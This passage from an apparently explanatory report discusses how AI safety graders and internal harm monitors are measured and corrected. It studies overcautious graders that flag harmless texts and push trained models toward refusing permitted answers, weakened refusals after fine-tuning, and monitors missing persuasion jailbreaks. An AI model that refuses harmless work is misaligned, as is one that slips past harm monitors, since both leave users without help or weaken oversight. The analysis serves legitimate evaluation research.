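Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used the same two positions to study models that had become less likely to refuse. Their 138 models were fine-tuned from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using ordinary instructions, code, mathematics and medical questions. Even so, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

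Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models and applied them to the fine-tuned ones without retraining. This tests whether the information survives in its original form, since a retrained probe could find it in a new one. The table shows the results for the 84 models whose refusals weakened.

| Position | Share of the original d′ that remained | Harmful requests missed at the original threshold |
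|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 103% (median) | 3% at most |
| End of the chat template | 38% (median) | 39% (median) |

At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests did not move. A change of threshold alone would not move only one group. The probes still ranked the requests well there, with AUCs of at least .981. Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more kept less of their original d′ (rank correlation −.87).

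Fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, so Cao and colleagues also froze a probe for request length. The length probe also lost some d′, but less than the harm probe did in the models whose refusals weakened, and its losses followed refusal less closely.

The near-perfect separation at the end of the request could largely reflect topic, because the harmful requests came from two collections of dangerous prompts and the harmless ones from two collections of everyday instructions. The pattern also held for requests from other sources, but the probes were weaker there from the start. Schwarz's probes, described earlier, were also nearly perfect on broad collections but much worse on pairs about the same topic. The results here show clearly whether a representation of harm survives, but not whether that representation is independent of topic.

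### Can an internal detector beat the model's own refusals?

Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a detector, Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations on a request with its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. On one Qwen model, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran a broader test of 38 internal detectors on 15 models, using requests reworded to be unlike the training examples.

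They first asked whether a detector responds to the request or to the model's plan to refuse it. For each pair of models, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered. If a detector's score depends only on the request, it can't be systematically higher in the model that refused. Scores from the end of the request showed little such difference, while scores from the end of the template tracked each model's own decision. However, a detector that responds to a tendency to refuse shared by all the models would also pass this test.

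Mishra and colleagues then compared the detectors with the model's refusals. A detector can catch more harmful requests just by flagging more requests, so they set each detector's threshold to flag the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused.

Detectors at the end of the template caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the model's refusals caught 32%. With equal false alarm rates, the difference in d′ is z(.44) − z(.32), or about 0.3. But in some of the extra catches, the model had refused in unusual words and the automatic labels had counted the refusal as an answer. The rest of the gain also tracked the model's decision to refuse.

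Detectors at the end of the request were more independent of the model's caution but caught fewer harmful requests than its refusals did. A classifier based on word counts ranked the requests better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Other probes there only matched classifiers trained on a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. A signal can therefore be independent of a model's caution and still contain little information beyond what the request's wording provides.

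Wording can also mislead dedicated safety classifiers. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that guard models' verdicts follow how explicitly a request states its harm, even where their AUCs are high. An apparent effect of topic could therefore be an effect of explicitness. For example, instructions for a nerve agent state their purpose openly, while the weaning guide that recommends honey never mentions harm. A crossed test should have people rate how explicit the harmful texts are and match the ratings across topics.

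### Looking for the shift inside a grader

These methods could help explain why a grader's c is 0.98 lower on aversive topics while its d′ stays the same. The experimenter trains a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless texts about neutral topics, then applies it unchanged to texts about aversive topics. The probe is read at the end of each text, before the grader reaches the question. If harmful and harmless texts both score about one standard deviation higher on aversive topics, an evidence shift becomes more likely. If the probe scores don't change but the verdicts do, the shift probably arises later.

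The choice of training texts affects the result, though. A probe trained only on neutral topics hasn't been trained to ignore words such as "nerve agent", so its scores might rise even if the grader doesn't use those words as evidence. A probe trained on all four cells learns to ignore the topic, so its scores might stay level even if the grader's verdict depends on the topic. Agreement between the two probes would be more convincing than either result alone.

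A shift that appears only after the text may not be a decision shift either. Activations at the question and answer cue can still incorporate evidence from the text, and just before the verdict they partly reflect the verdict itself. A probe at that point may detect only that the grader is about to output "harmful".

Copying activations between a grader and its version from before safety training would test the cause more directly. If the gap in c between topics shrank when the experimenter replaced the activations at the words of the text, safety training would have changed how the grader represents the text. If the gap shrank only when the experimenter replaced the later activations, safety training would have changed how the grader turns that representation into a verdict. Laubrock's results for OLMo 2 and Apertus suggest that the answer could differ between graders. The test requires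 the weights of both versions, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial graders.

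## Can the scores of a biased grader be corrected?

A developer can correct a grader's bias by moving its threshold, but this doesn't improve its discrimination. For example, two graders might each flag 31% of the harmless texts on aversive topics. The first has a d′ of 1.97 and catches 93% of the harmful texts, while the second has a d′ of 0.99 and catches 69%. If the developer raises both thresholds until each grader flags only 7% of the harmless texts, the first still catches 69% of the harmful texts, but the second catches only 31%.

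Many people who use graders want to know what share of a model's answers is harmful. They can estimate that share even when some verdicts are wrong, if they know the grader's hit rate and false alarm rate.

### From the share flagged to the true rate

Let r be the true share of harmful texts and p the share that the grader flags. The grader flags harmful texts at the rate H and harmless ones at the rate F, so

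p = r × H + (1 − r) × F

Solving for r gives

r = (p − F)/(H − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The table shows it applied to the grader from the four-cell test, where 10% of the texts on each kind of topic are harmful. The pooled rates are H = .81 and F = .19.

| Topic | H | F | Share flagged | Corrected with the topic's own rates | Corrected with pooled rates |
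|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversive | .93 | .31 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Neutral | .69 | .07 | 13% | 10% | −9% |

The pooled false alarm rate is 12 points too low for aversive topics and 12 points too high for neutral ones. The correction divides by H − F, which is .62 here, so each mismatch becomes an error of 19 points in the corrected rate. If H − F were .20, the error would be 60 points. An analyst can tell from a negative rate that the error rates don't fit the texts, but 29% looks plausible, so the error could go unnoticed.

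An extreme threshold can make H − F small, as can poor discrimination. Mistral-medium-3, which graded the companion conversations described earlier, missed no harmful ones but flagged 90% of the harmless ones, so its H − F is about .10. If its d′ is about 2.2, moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise H − F to .72. A developer should therefore fix an extreme threshold before trying to correct the averages.

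If a grader fails nothing, p is 0 and the corrected rate can't rise above 0, whatever the error rates are. This happened in *Catching One in Five*, where Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check failed none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. The language model judge had often noted such defects, but the software that issued the pass or fail verdicts never read its scores.

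### How certain is the corrected rate?

The analyst has to estimate H and F from texts that people have labelled. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate:

variance of r ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × F(1 − F)/n₀ + r² × H(1 − H)/n₁] ÷ (H − F)²

Here n is the number of texts with only the grader's verdict, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful texts. Grading takes little compute, so n can be large enough to make the first term negligible. With 100 labelled texts of each kind on the aversive topic, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −3% to 23%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from F, because most of the texts are harmless. Labelling 180 harmless and 20 harmful texts instead would narrow the interval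 to between 0% and 20%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample to find a good split.

Their simulations used a grader with an H of .9 and an F of .3, and 200 labelled texts. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas intervals around the raw share of texts flagged almost never did, except at a few true rates.

An analyst with 200 human labels could also ignore the grader and report the share of those texts that is harmful. Prediction-powered inference starts from that share and uses the grader to adjust it:

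estimate = share harmful in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in the whole collection − share flagged in the labelled sample)

If the grader flags a larger share of the labelled sample than of the collection, the sample probably contains too large a share of harmful texts, so the adjustment lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, while a λ of 0 ignores the grader. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. The table compares the methods for the aversive topic, with 200 labelled texts drawn at random and a very large number of graded ones.

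| Method | 95% interval around 10% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±6.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.24 | ±3.8 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate H and F, and does not use the number of harmful texts among the 200. Even PPI++ barely improves on the human labels alone, because this grader's verdicts give little information about which texts are harmful when only one in ten is.

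Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the λ = 1 method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader, and that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes/no labels. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With 10% of the votes as labels, the Rogan–Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

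Lee and colleagues likewise found that human labels alone outperformed the Rogan–Gladen correction for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena. The correction did better on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. When the hit rate and the correct rejection rate are equal, both have to exceed about .85 before the correction can outperform human labels alone.

Unlike the λ = 1 method, Rogan–Gladen allows the labelled sample to have a different share of harmful texts from the collection. Suppose the labels come from a balanced test on the aversive topic. The grader flags 62% of the test texts, 12 points more than the true 50%. The λ = 1 method subtracts those 12 points from the 37% flagged in the collection and gets 25%, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%.

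The labelled texts have to be as hard to grade as those in the collection, and matched pairs are deliberately hard. If the grader flagged 31% of the museum labels in a test but only 10% of ordinary harmless texts on the topic, it would flag 18% of the collection, and the correction would return an impossible −20%. A four-cell test is good for diagnosing a grader, but a random labelled sample from the collection is better for correcting its scores. Refusals to grade also have to count the same way in the labelled texts and the collection.

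Rare harms are especially difficult to measure. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates every day what share of Pinterest views goes to content that breaks a policy. If the true share is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured share. Their rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. They estimate the error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the content, because estimates from a convenient set of examples can be wrong.

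### When the models write about different subjects

To save on expensive labels, H and F can be estimated once and reused for every model under evaluation, provided the grader's verdict depends only on whether the text is harmful. Lee and colleagues note that length, style or the type of prompt could break this assumption. A grader's aversion to certain topics also breaks it.

Suppose models A and B each write harmful texts 10% of the time on every topic. Model A writes mostly about aversive topics and model B mostly about neutral ones.

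| Model | Texts on aversive topics | H | F | Share flagged | Corrected with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | .88 | .26 | 32% | 22% |
| B | 20% | .74 | .12 | 18% | −2% |

The models are equally safe, but their scores differ by 14 points under the grader's raw verdicts and by 23 points after the correction. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the grader's error rates separately for each group of texts, correcting the scores within each group, and then combining them. With the two topics as groups, the corrected figure is 10% for both models.

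*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared error rates can fail badly on real data. Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
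| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ got the direction right, and its interval did not contain the true value. H − F was .38 for Qwen's answers but only .09 for Gemma's. Both models answered biology questions, so subject doesn't explain the gap. So although matching the topics is necessary for a grader with an aversion, it doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

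Fiedler recommends checking whether H − F differs between the models before sharing error rates. He warns that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In the topic aversion example with models A and B, H − F is .62 for both, so this check would miss the problem. Comparing H and F separately, which is also on his reporting checklist, would reveal it.

Estimating separate error rates takes many labels, as Crayton (2026) found in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. An automatic scorer checked for unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists, given in response to six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was .916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the kind of prompt. With only 48 answers for each kind, even a range that wide could be due to chance.

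Crayton then compared two of the prompts on the same 300 cases. The scorer found 11.3 points more unsupported claims with one prompt than with the other. A more careful rater found a difference of 7.0 points, but it was another language model and may also be wrong. Correcting the scorer's results with separate error rates gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. Crayton concludes that, where feasible, having the reference rater label the compared cases directly is better than correcting the scorer.

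### Which remedies change the verdicts?

A corrected average doesn't show which flagged texts are harmless. If the grader blocks a harmless museum label, the label stays blocked even after the analyst corrects the average to 10%. Only some of the remedies change such verdicts.

| Remedy | Changes individual verdicts? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each topic | Yes | Graded scores and labels for each topic |
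| Correcting each topic's average | No | H and F for each topic, or a random labelled sample |
| Comparing models within a topic | No | Equal error rates for both models |
| A different grader | Yes | A new test on every topic |
| Human labels for the affected topics | Yes, for the texts people read | Reviewers' time |

When only the criterion has shifted, the most direct remedy is to set a threshold for each topic. This requires scores, because the developer can't adjust the threshold of a grader that returns only yes or no.

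*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to many groups at once. The grader outputs a probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. The method then adjusts these probabilities until they match people's choices within each group and each range of probability. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points across five datasets. The method can find groups from numerical summaries of the texts, but naming the groups reduced the remaining bias further. The named groups concerned the answers' position, length and model family, so the method's effect on topic aversion is unknown. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and the adjusted probabilities depend on how common harm is in the labelled data.

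*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make better use of a few labels when correcting averages. The method estimates H, F and the true rate together, and keeps H and F within ranges that are plausible given the labelled texts. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. A version with separate error rates for several groups had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The groups were levels of the grader's confidence, but an analyst could use topics instead.

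Comparing models within a topic needs the least information. If H and F are the same for both models, the false alarm rate cancels:

p_A − p_B = (H − F) × (r_A − r_B)

If 10% of one model's texts on nerve agents are harmful and 20% of a second model's are, the grader flags 37.2% of the first model's texts and 43.4% of the second's. This 6.2-point gap has the same sign as the true 10-point gap but is smaller. Dividing it by .62, the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate on this topic, gives the true gap. To compare the models overall, the analyst can average these within-topic gaps, giving each topic the same weight for both models.

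The main remedy for poor discrimination is to use a different grader. Trying one takes fairly little work, because the developer can run it on the texts that people have already labelled. But the new grader may have the same aversion as the old one, so the developer has to measure H and F for each topic again.

Human review can be limited to the texts that the grader flags. Of 1,000 texts on aversive topics, the grader flags 372, of which 93 are harmful. Reviewers who read all 372 can clear the 279 false alarms, but they never see the 7 harmful texts that the grader missed.

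### Choosing a low threshold on purpose

A developer might want that low threshold. Here are the errors the same grader would make at each of its two thresholds on those 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful.

| Criterion | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −0.49 | 7 | 279 |
| +0.49 | 31 | 63 |

The lower threshold catches 24 more harmful texts but raises 216 more false alarms, or nine for each extra catch. It is the better of the two if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when a miss is a usable recipe for a nerve agent and a false alarm means a reviewer spends two minutes reading a museum label. It is much harder to believe when the developer trains a model on the verdicts, because each false alarm then pushes the model to avoid a harmless answer.

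The right threshold therefore depends on what the verdicts are for, and no threshold set in training suits every use. A developer who doesn't know that the grader is already cautious may also add to its caution. Suppose the developer assumes that the grader's criterion is +0.49 on aversive topics, as it is on neutral ones, and lowers the cut-off by 0.98 to be safe. The criterion on aversive topics is already −0.49, so it falls to −1.47, and the grader flags 69% of the harmless texts.

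Setting the threshold openly means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each hit, choosing the threshold accordingly, and publishing H and F for each topic. Dobi and colleagues similarly look for the prompt with the lowest false alarm rate that still reaches a required hit rate. They compare the grader with human labels before a new measurement goes live and keep checking it afterwards. If a model update moves the threshold, the developer can notice and move it back.
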